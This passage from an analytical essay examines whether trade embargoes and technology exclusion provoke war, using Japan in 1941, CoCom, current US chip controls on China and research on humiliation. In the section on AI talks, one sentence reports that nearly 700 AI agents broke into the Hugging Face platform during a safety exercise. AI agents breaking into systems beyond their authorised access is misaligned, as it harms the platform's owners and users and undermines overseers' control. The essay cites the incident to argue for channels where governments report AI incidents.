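Researchers try to correct for this by comparing pairs with similar power, alliances and histories. But they cannot measure everything governments know about a quarrel, including how much each side cares about it. Threats also make the comparison harder, because a country that gives in to a threat never appears in a list of imposed sanctions. The list therefore contains mainly stubborn countries, which are also more likely to fight. Venteicher reports that Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, examined American threats of sanctions from 1975 to 1994 and found that they worked without being carried out in 56% of trade cases and 92% of environmental ones.

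Selection could also hide some of the danger, because a government that expects sanctions to start a war may not impose them, which keeps the most dangerous cases out of the data. T. Clifton Morgan and Valerie Schwebach, whose work Venteicher reviews, found that sanctions were associated with slightly less armed conflict, though chance could explain that result. They found much stronger evidence that a large gap in military power makes fighting less likely, because the weaker side usually gives way.

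Sanctions are a statistical warning sign of war, but this is poor evidence that they cause it. Finding out whether a trade cut-off changed a government's mind requires looking at what its leaders knew and said. Historians have unusually good records of this for Japan in 1941.

### Japan, 1940–41

Japan had almost no oil of its own and bought about 80% of its supply from the United States. It had been fighting a full-scale war in China since July 1937, and American fuel and scrap metal helped sustain that war. The US government tightened its export controls in stages.

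| Date | What Japan did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| July 1939 | Continued its war in China | Gave six months' notice that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty |
| July 1940 | Pressed Britain and France to close supply routes into China | Restricted exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap metal |
| September 1940 | Occupied northern Indochina and signed an alliance with Germany and Italy | Banned sales of all scrap iron and steel to Japan |
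| July 1941 | Occupied southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies | Froze Japanese assets |

President Franklin Roosevelt had avoided cutting off ordinary oil because he feared that Japan would seize the Dutch East Indies to replace it. The freeze did not formally ban oil sales, but Japan now needed a licence to export the oil and separate permission to pay for it with frozen dollars. Officials led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, withheld the permission to pay, and the oil stopped. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended this. Edward Miller argues in *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) that the financial freeze did far more damage than the earlier trade controls, because the war in Europe had left the dollar as the only major currency Japan could use to buy abroad. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also froze Japanese assets,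 so Japan lost its other main sources of oil.

Japan's leaders met in the emperor's presence on 6 September. Suzuki Teiichi, who ran the government's Planning Board, warned that the stock of liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict civilian rationing. The leaders decided to finish preparing for war by late October and to choose war if negotiations showed no promise by early October. That deadline passed, Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro resigned, and General Tojo Hideki replaced him. At a meeting on 23 October, Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, complained that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour.

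Japan's leaders saw three options. They could accept American terms, which would probably mean giving up most of what Japan had won in China. They could wait, but their fuel would run down while the United States built a much larger navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Or they could seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. They believed this meant fighting the United States as well, since American forces in the Philippines sat beside the tanker route home.

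Tojo told a second conference on 5 November that the armed forces would have no oil in two years and that Japan would sink to a third-class country if it did nothing. Nobody had a plan for defeating the United States. Nagano was confident about the first two years of a war but would promise nothing about the years after that. The leaders hoped that early victories and German success in Europe would persuade the Americans to settle.

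On 20 November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to the freeze. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, considered a three-month truce with limited oil sales. He dropped the idea after China objected and Britain expressed doubts, and on 26 November he asked Japan to withdraw from China and all of Indochina. The carriers bound for Pearl Harbor had already sailed, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

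### Did the embargo cause the war?

The oil embargo is the best explanation for the timing of Japan's decision to go to war. It set a date after which Japan could no longer fight, and Japanese leaders discussed that date repeatedly at their conferences. Scott Sagan, in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), argues that the decision was not irrational, because the leaders knew how much stronger the United States was but thought that waiting would be worse. In his view, Washington meant economic pressure to deter Japan, but it had the opposite effect. As long as some oil was flowing, Japan had something to lose by moving south. Once the embargo began, the United States had used its strongest economic threat and could offer only to lift the embargo.

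The conflict had deeper causes, though. Japan was already trying to conquer China, and the United States imposed its controls largely in response. Japan had also allied itself with Germany, which made Americans see its advance as part of a wider threat. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders decided to push south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The expected decline of the Japanese fleet would also have given the navy a reason to fight early, regardless of its oil supply.

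Jeffrey Record, in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), blames both governments. He holds Japan responsible for the aggression that led to the crisis, but thinks Washington left it to choose between war and a surrender that no Japanese government of the time could accept. Copeland puts more weight on trade, arguing that Japan's expectations of future trade had been worsening since Western countries raised tariffs in the early 1930s. He also argues that Roosevelt tightened the embargo partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June. Japan shelved its plans for such an attack in August, so the embargo may have made war with the Soviet Union less likely and war with the United States more likely.

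The 1941 oil embargo on Japan made its already dangerous quarrel with the United States urgent. Without the embargo, Japan probably would not have attacked the United States that December, because its navy was reluctant to fight and would have had no reason to hurry. It is much harder to say whether the two countries would have stayed at peace, since Japan would still have been fighting in China and might have moved against the British and Dutch colonies a year later.

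### Fear of blockade between the wars

A government may react to the danger of a trade cut-off long before one happens. *The Economic Weapon* (2022), by the historian Nicholas Mulder, describes how this happened after the First World War. The Allied blockade had contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths from hunger and disease. The victors then gave the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, the power to impose similar measures on any member that went to war in breach of its rules. They hoped that the threat alone would prevent war.

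Mulder argues that the threat of losing trade restrained some small states but frightened Germany, Italy and Japan into making themselves harder to blockade. The League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy in November 1935 for invading Ethiopia. It left out oil, partly because Britain and France feared that Mussolini would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. Italy conquered Ethiopia anyway, and Mussolini made self-sufficiency a national goal. In 1936 Hitler launched his Four-Year Plan, which invested heavily in synthetic fuel and rubber. Japan was building an economic bloc in Manchuria and northern China.

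None of these countries could supply everything it needed from its own territory, so the search for self-sufficiency became a reason for conquest. Conquest brought more sanctions, or the fear of them, which made self-sufficiency seem more urgent. This danger differs from the one in the trade statistics because here a frightened government gives up trade itself, which weakens trade's peaceful effect.

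It is hard to tell how much fear of blockade added to ambitions these governments already had. Hitler had written about seizing land in the east a decade before the League sanctioned Italy, and an army that plans to attack its neighbours will want secure supplies anyway. Fear of blockade explains the timing of synthetic-fuel plants better than it explains the wish to conquer. Still, Mulder's history shows why a leading state should not assume that a rival will stay dependent while the leading state decides whether to use its economic power.

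### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The longest technology embargo of modern times did not end in war between the two sides. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Until 1994 its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial technology whose sale to communist countries they restricted. By the 1970s and 1980s, computers and electronics were among the main items on the lists.

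Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is the standard history of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. He distinguishes economic warfare, which aims to weaken a rival's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds only what would directly help the rival's armed forces. The United States favoured economic warfare in the early years, but its European allies wanted to sell to the East, and in 1954 CoCom sharply cut its lists of restricted exports. The embargo lasted partly because it was narrow enough for the allies to tolerate.

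Western technology also reached the Soviet Union despite the embargo. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold it equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Soviet spies collected Western designs on a large scale, and from the late 1960s Soviet engineers built a family of computers by copying IBM's. Copying saved effort but tended to keep Soviet computers behind the ones they copied. Scholars still dispute how much the embargo, rather than the weaknesses of a planned economy, caused the Soviet lag.

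CoCom shows that a leader can deny a hostile rival advanced technology for decades without fighting it directly, though the embargo may still have done harm. The superpowers went through crises over Berlin and Cuba and fought through allies in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere. Few historians put export controls among the main causes of those conflicts, but Copeland argues that Washington's refusal to trade deepened Soviet suspicion in the late 1940s and that the prospect of more trade helped calm relations later. The harsher embargo on China is another case in which conflict led to the trade cutoff, since the United States ended all trade in December 1950, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War.

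### Why one embargo ended in war

| | Japan, 1941 | Soviet bloc under CoCom |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | About 80% of its oil came from the United States | Little trade with the West, and its own oil, coal and metals |
| Speed | Two years of tightening, then almost complete within days | Controls began before much trade had developed, then loosened and tightened over decades |
| Alternatives | Oil in the Dutch East Indies, which it could get only by force | Its own industry, other sellers, smuggling and spying |
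| Nuclear weapons | None on either side | Soviet Union armed from 1949 |
| Terms for lifting the cut | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | No single demand that would end it |

The cases differ in every row, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered most. Records from Tokyo suggest that Japan's dependence on imported oil and its alternative sources were important. Japan's leaders calculated how much oil they had and looked for the nearest place to get more. Moscow never faced a comparable calculation, because a shortage of Western computers slowed its development but did not stop its ships. When President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet Union bought more from Argentina and other countries. Advanced chips are more like the computers CoCom restricted than like Japan's oil. But a government that expects AI to decide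 its future might still see slow development as a threat to its survival.

The speed of the cutoff mattered because it forced Japan to decide soon. Japan had about four months between the freeze on its assets and its final decision for war, and four years of war in China made a compromise harder to reach. A gradual embargo gives the target time to find substitutes, as the interwar powers tried to do. That makes a desperate attack less likely, but it also reduces the leader's leverage over the rival.

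Nuclear weapons would probably have kept the superpowers from fighting over trade even if the Soviet Union had been more dependent on it. North Korea, which has a tiny economy, provides a partial test of this claim. Venteicher notes that in April 2009 it said it would treat any sanctions over its rocket launch as a declaration of war. The Security Council tightened sanctions that June, and no war followed. The next year North Korea shelled a South Korean island, though nothing suggests that sanctions were the reason. Nuclear weapons seem to have limited how far such disputes escalated without preventing smaller clashes.

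Leaders can change the terms for lifting an embargo more easily than any other part of it. Copeland's theory suggests that a rival will be calmer if it can see a realistic way to get its trade back. In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on its letting more citizens, mainly Jews, emigrate. Moscow rejected the trade agreement early the next year and relations worsened, but the Soviet Union could manage without the trade, whereas Japan in 1941 needed oil. Hull considered a truce that would have supplied some oil if Japan withdrew from southern Indochina, which Japan had offered to do. Six days after that offer, he asked Japan to leave China, a much larger concession.

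## What has followed from keeping advanced chips and models from China?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. This is the only sustained attempt so far to exclude a rival from AI, so it is the closest there is to a direct test of exclusion's effects. China has limited mineral exports in retaliation, put pressure on American companies and spent heavily on its own chips. The two countries have not fought, and their presidents met three times in 2026.

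### What the United States has withheld

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. America's October 2022 rules required a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China, and officials normally refused it. The rules also covered chipmaking equipment and applied to some foreign companies. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that this dragged in Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment. The Dutch government had barred ASML since 2019 from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In 2023 it also barred sales of the best of an older type, called DUV machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*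 (2026).

Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply with the rules, which Washington then tightened. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of one such chip, the H20, but reversed the ban that July. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China a stronger chip, the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, buyers had to pass checks, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the US charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

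The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government let in few of the chips. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, so some trade had begun since Lutnick suggested there was none. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

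A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved against Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in other countries. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the new rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Existing data centres have 90 days to get approval. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling.

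The proposed MATCH Act would give American allies eight months to stop selling China most of the DUV chipmaking machines it can still buy. In early December 2026, Congress was deciding whether to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

### Models and copying

A model is harder to withhold than a chip, because anyone who can query it can collect its answers in bulk and use them to train another model. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of the original model's ability without the cost of developing it. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, but users there can reach them through intermediaries.

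By May 2026 the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Beijing accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" over possible investigations into distillation by Chinese companies. Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is about distilling other companies' models without permission.

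Outsiders cannot tell how much of China's progress comes from copying. If much of it does, Chinese companies would advance more slowly alone than the gap of six or seven months suggests, and blocking distillation would widen that gap. Smuggling creates a similar uncertainty. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

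### How China retaliated

China's strongest leverage is its control of minerals. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and dominates the supply of rare earths, which go into magnets for cars, motors and missiles. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) trace how China's export restrictions built up.

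| Date of Chinese measure | What the United States had done | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Restricted chips and equipment, with Dutch and Japanese help | Restricted exports of gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Widened chip controls and blacklisted more than 140 Chinese entities | Banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announced tariffs on most of the world | Restricted exports of seven rare earths |
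| October 2025 | Extended technology controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Greatly widened its rare-earth controls |
| November 2026 | Restricted some foreign-made robots in July | Announced export licences for certain advanced robots |

China also made it harder for American companies to do business there. WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series Of Measures To Counter US Export Restrictions* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that regulators re-examined an American chipmaker's merger that they had previously allowed. The company had promised to keep supplying Chinese customers, but the American controls stopped it. On the day of the December 2024 minerals ban, four Chinese industry associations urged their members to be cautious about buying American chips. The car manufacturers' association said arbitrary rule changes had undermined trust in the supply.

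The October 2025 escalation ended in a truce when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and each side suspended its latest controls for a year. They later extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The Chinese restrictions seem to have worked, since The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits them with helping to make Washington back down.

China responded more cautiously to the rule on rented chips. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", but a week later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban by two months. It kept general licensing requirements and a prohibition on sales to American military users in force. On 30 November it announced the robot controls, which The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls a tit-for-tat move. Chinese companies shipped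 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of the year. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official explanation that the robots have military uses and that such controls are common international practice, which is much like Washington's case for restricting chips.

### How self-reliant has China become?

CSIS reports that China launched an $8 billion national AI fund in 2025 and a $295 billion spending plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). TrendForce expects the foreign share to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

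These market shares overstate China's self-reliance because they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and probably miss many smuggled ones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computers provide 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%. Even if Chinese suppliers had made 80% of the remaining 54%, domestic chips would provide only about 43% of the total.

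China's chipmakers also struggle with quality. SMIC, the largest, uses DUV machines to make AI chips for Huawei, but industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips work, compared with the usual 80%. One analyst thinks Chinese companies have reached the limit of what those machines can do.

The November rule has already hurt Chinese developers. Tencent's president said it would slow the company's model training. Z.ai has delayed its next model, possibly until the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to lease computing power in Indonesia. Smaller companies are likely to suffer most, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, because they need to keep releasing new models to attract investment. But the largest companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and Beijing could still let in the H200s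 from Hong Kong.

China's progress seems to have made its government less worried about existing controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says Xi regularly raised export controls with President Biden, but neither government mentioned them in its first accounts of the September 2026 summit. Chan attributes the change to China's growing confidence in its own chips. But Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, said in November that new controls still upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Copeland's theory would predict both reactions, because a government can adjust to losses it has already suffered and still fear further ones.

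It is harder to tell whether self-reliance has also made China less restrained. China has less to lose from a complete break than it did in 2022, but it extended the truce and has held back its strongest mineral controls. Its ability to retaliate depends on minerals rather than chips, so a more confident China could be calmer about American controls and still retaliate against new ones.

### Talks on AI

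The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Former Biden officials say the Chinese side tied progress on safety to the removal of chip controls. Later that year Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little else followed.

Two years later, at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that leaving chips for other meetings might improve the atmosphere. The two governments more or less did this before their September summit in Washington, where they agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

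A channel for reporting AI incidents to each other could stop the United States or China from mistaking an accident for an attack. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might suspect the American government. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Neither step requires the United States to share its technology, which Trump made clear he would not do. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the summit. He put the lead at a year or more, well above most estimates.

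The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on rented chips took effect. They promised to draw up a plan for "strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Trump also said he and Xi wanted minimal safeguards on AI but had not discussed what those would be. The first session of the official dialogue was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

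Triolo argued in 2025 that American policy had blocked progress on an international safety regime and would continue to do so. That claim seems too strong, because the 2026 talks went ahead with nearly all the controls still in place. But the talks have produced little so far, and nothing that would limit either country's AI programme.

### Did the controls bring conflict closer?

The controls clearly increased economic retaliation. The best evidence is from December 2024, when China banned mineral sales to the United States alone, one day after Washington widened its chip controls. China's limits on rare earths in April 2025 are much weaker evidence, because China was responding mainly to tariffs. The trade war would probably have led to some limits even without the chip controls.

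There is no comparable sign that the controls caused militarised disputes. China's major military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 and May 2024 followed political events rather than new chip controls. The first came after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, two months before the first chip rules. The second came after Taiwan inaugurated a president whom Beijing calls a separatist. But four years is a short time to judge the controls, and fear of falling behind could affect military plans long before outsiders noticed.

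China would have wanted its own chip industry even without the controls. It set ambitious targets in 2015, and American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 showed how vulnerable China was. But Chinese companies would have bought more from Nvidia, so Huawei would have had fewer customers and Chinese AI developers more computing power. The AI gap between the two countries would probably be smaller. Beijing would then have less reason to fear American dominance, but its armed forces might have better AI, and a smaller lead might frighten Washington.

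### Are the controls worth the risk?

Supporters of the controls want to limit what China's armed forces and hackers can do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies. Bessent argues that American companies need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. The delays at Tencent and Z.ai suggest that chip shortages slow Chinese developers.

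It is less clear that the shortage slows the Chinese military. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, and a government can give its armed forces priority for scarce chips. The controls may therefore hold back commercial AI long before they affect weapons. They would hinder the military most if weapons came to depend on the newest models, or if armed forces needed to run huge numbers of AI agents at once.

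Triolo objects that the companies developing China's best models are civilian, with few or no military links. That is only partly reassuring, because many of their models are open-weight and the Chinese military can download them. His stronger argument is that the controls have, by his estimate, cost the chip industry and its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would have paid for research. This could shrink the American lead, as the effect on equipment makers shows. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

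Supporters also value the controls as bargaining power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit deal in which Washington held off new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. Washington was bargaining with the threat of new controls, but it has been much less willing to bargain away existing ones. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that controls imposed for national security were not negotiable. The November rule left Washington with less to threaten, much as the 1941 freeze did with Japan. According to CNA, Trump has suggested that Chinese companies might get Blackwell chips after two or three years, when Nvidia has better ones. That gives Beijing a reason to wait, but no way to get the chips sooner.

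This bargaining power is also limited because Beijing can refuse the chips, as it mostly did when Washington offered access to the H200. Bessent blamed the refusal on China's wish to build its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind. Repeated American reversals probably strengthened that wish, because a company that plans around Nvidia's chips could lose its supply the next time Washington changes the rules.

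Chinese officials reject the security argument altogether. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calls the November rule "economic coercion" and an attempt to suppress China's high-tech industries. Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributes the rule to political pressure and rivalry between departments in Washington. That explanation has some support, since the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, a leading opponent of chip controls, resigned over a scandal. He returned within two weeks. He Weiwen, a trade specialist at the Center for China and Globalization, describes trade as the anchor of US-China relations and says Washington must address the friction it has created.

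Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, so it is unlikely to print scholars who think the controls are justified, but it does print some who admit that the controls work. In its article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang says the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", though he expects China to do well at making AI cheap and widely available.

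### Taiwan's chip factories

Some people think TSMC's factories protect Taiwan from attack, an idea often called the silicon shield. An invasion would probably wreck the factories or cut them off from foreign parts and engineers, so China would lose chips that its own companies need. The United States would also lose its main supply of chips, which gives it a reason to defend Taiwan.

Excluding China from advanced chips weakens this shield by reducing what China would lose in an attack. Suppose an attack would stop production worth 10 a year to China and 30 to the United States. If export controls cut China's benefit from the factories to 2, China would lose 2 a year instead of 10, while the American loss would still be 30. A Chinese government that saw AI as a race might even count the American loss as a gain.

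Triolo thinks the danger would be greatest if Beijing believed that American companies were close to reaching AGI with Taiwanese chips. China might then act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. Its motive would be the same as in a preventive war, but the target would be the leading state's supplier, which is much closer to China and easier to attack than American data centres.

So far, China has remained more dependent on TSMC than the controls were meant to allow. Nearly half of its AI computing power comes from Nvidia chips that its companies rent or smuggle. TSMC makes most of these chips, as well as the H200s in Hong Kong. If the November rule works, it will reduce that dependence. It will also slow Chinese developers, which could make an American breakthrough look more likely and more threatening. Selling China more Taiwanese-made chips would increase its dependence on TSMC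 and could make a breakthrough look less likely and less threatening, but it would also help China's AI programme.

Chips are only one of the things Beijing would have to consider in deciding whether to invade Taiwan. It claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and an invasion would risk enormous losses, the collapse of China's foreign trade and war with a nuclear-armed United States. At Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump about Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support its independence. A declaration of independence would be far more likely to start a war than a new chip rule. In such a crisis, losing access to TSMC would matter little to China compared with the risk of nuclear war.

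## How do humiliation and grievance lead to aggression?

Critics of exclusion expect a humiliated rival to be more willing to fight, even when fighting would leave it worse off. Researchers have looked for this effect in two centuries of wars and in surveys of people who have reason to feel humiliated. They disagree about how strong it is, and some think humiliation makes people less likely to fight.

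### Material loss, lost standing and injustice

The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart defines humiliation in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) as an emotional response to an apparently undeserved loss of status in the eyes of others. She says humiliated people blame someone else for their fall, whereas people who feel shame accept the blame. Humiliated people also doubt their own strength, while anger makes people feel powerful. *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022) reviews the book and includes her reply.

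A single policy can harm a rival in three ways. If the leader in AI stops selling it chips, the rival's companies train their models more slowly, which is a material loss. Other governments may begin to treat the rival as a second-rank power, which is a loss of standing. Its people may also believe that the leader is applying a rule it would never accept for itself, which gives them a sense of injustice. These harms can occur separately. An earthquake makes a country poorer without any injustice, and a country can lose standing in a contest that everyone considers fair. Humiliation in Barnhart's sense requires lost standing and a sense of injustice, but not material loss.

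Each harm needs a different remedy. Resuming chip sales would make up for the material loss, and an apology might address the injustice. But Barnhart thinks an apology only partly relieves humiliation, because the humiliated state still has to prove to itself and others that it is capable. Winning a war can do this, but she thinks diplomatic successes, new technology or large public works might also restore the state's confidence. A rival that builds its own excellent chip may therefore recover its pride without attacking anyone.

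### From an insult to an attack

Several things have to happen before a humiliating event leads to an attack, and something can go wrong at each step.

| Step | What can prevent it |
|---|---|
| People feel that their country has been humiliated | They never hear about the event, care little about national standing, or think their country deserved it |
| They demand a forceful response | They feel powerless, or an apology satisfies them |
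| Their leader gains by giving them one | The government can suppress protest, or tough words are enough |
| The state attacks | It is too weak, fears nuclear retaliation, or finds another way to regain status |

American spy flights over the Soviet Union illustrate how a humiliated government can stop short of force. Soviet leaders resented the flights for years but said nothing, because their air defences could not reach the U-2 aircraft. In May 1960 they shot one down. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, demanded an apology from President Eisenhower and did not get one, and their summit in Paris collapsed. Relations became much worse, but neither side went to war.

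In 1962 the United States forced the Soviet Union to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. Barnhart treats the Soviet nuclear build-up of the late 1960s as a reaction to that humiliation. But the Soviet government also had an obvious military reason to want more missiles, since it had just lost a confrontation with a country that had far more of them.

### Why aggression may come late and hit someone else

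Barnhart used records of militarised disputes to compare states that had recently lost a war with states that had not. The defeated states were 42% more likely to start a dispute in the ten years after their defeat. An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance of starting a dispute to about 14%. The figure covers all disputes, not just wars.

A humiliated state may spend years rebuilding its army and economy before it risks a fight, because it doubts its own strength and another failure would be too damaging. This delay makes the effects of humiliation hard to observe, since a quiet decade could mean either that people have accepted their country's lower position or that the government is waiting until it is stronger.

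The victim may also be a country that had nothing to do with the original humiliation. In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), Barnhart examined territorial changes between 1816 and 2000. Great powers that had lost territory against their will were more likely to try to seize land later, particularly from third states, and rarely took direct revenge. A great power has high status to lose, so it looks for a weaker opponent it can defeat to show that it still matters. France, for example, took Tunis in 1881, ten years after losing a war to Germany. Small powers, by contrast, were more likely to target the state that had beaten them.

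If the same pattern held for AI, a humiliated China might put more pressure on the Philippines or Vietnam than on the United States. Washington could then conclude that its policy was safe because Beijing had not retaliated against Americans. But any government that wants more territory has reason to target a weak neighbour rather than a nuclear-armed superpower, so this pressure would not prove humiliation was the cause.

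The same difficulty affects the historical evidence. A lost war changes a country's economy, population, politics and army, all of which could lead to later disputes. Michael Masterson, a reviewer in the roundtable by Rathbun and colleagues, thinks it is impossible to rule out all of these alternatives. Another reviewer, Kathleen Powers, notes that countries that want to recover what they lost would also start more disputes. She finds that explanation less convincing for Barnhart's finding that the increase in disputes is larger after a defeat by a weaker opponent. Such a defeat is more embarrassing, but it doesn't obviously give a country more to recover.

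Powers also points out that Italy and Britain joined the race for African colonies without having suffered a defeat like France's. Barnhart replies that states seek status partly to avoid future humiliation, as Italy did. This may be true, but it makes her theory harder to test, because humiliated states and states that fear humiliation would then behave the same way.

Research on status applies more closely to a country that falls behind in AI without being defeated. Jonathan Renshon, another political scientist, studies status deficits, in which a state receives less recognition than it believes it deserves. His *Status Deficits and War* (2016) measures recognition through the network of diplomatic ties between countries. States with larger deficits were more likely to start wars and militarised disputes, especially when they lacked recognition among their peers rather than in the world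 as a whole.

Renshon thinks these states fight to raise their status rather than out of anger, and he found that starting a conflict did raise a state's status over the next five and ten years. In a roundtable on his later book, *Fighting for Status* (2017), Barnhart notes that starting a conflict raised status almost as much as starting and winning one, possibly because dissatisfied states choose opponents they can easily beat (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*). Robert Trager raises a more basic problem. A state has a status deficit when it is powerful but poorly recognised, so Renshon's results might partly reflect that powerful states can fight more easily.

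Whether Barnhart or Renshon is right affects what an AI-leading state should do. If states fight for status because status brings benefits, the leading state could offer an easier way to get it, such as a prominent role in setting international rules for AI. If they fight because they are hurt and angry, the same offer might come too late or look condescending.

### Do humiliated people want to fight?

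Surveys can test the first steps from an insult to an attack more directly. Barnhart had some Americans read one of four short accounts of American foreign-policy failures or of other countries disrespecting the United States, while a control group read nothing. Those who read an account felt more humiliated and were more likely to support aggressive policies. The effect was larger among Democrats, whose support rose to roughly the level of Republicans who had read the same accounts. People who identified closely with the United States felt the most humiliated.

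The accounts could also have made readers think that the United States was in danger, and anger explained more of the increase in support for aggression than humiliation did. *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* (Masterson, 2022) used surveys and laboratory experiments to try to isolate the effect of humiliation. It tested whether humiliation carried over into unrelated decisions, where the humiliating event gave people no reason to choose conflict. Masterson argues that humiliation increases people's preference for conflict and so leaves fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

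The earlier bargaining example shows how this could cause a war. Both sides would benefit from any reliable deal that gave the rival between 0.3 and 0.5 of each year's gains. Now suppose that accepting a deal feels like surrender, and the rival wants an extra 0.1 a year to put up with it. Then only deals that give the rival between 0.4 and 0.5 will work. If it wants more than an extra 0.2, no deal is possible.

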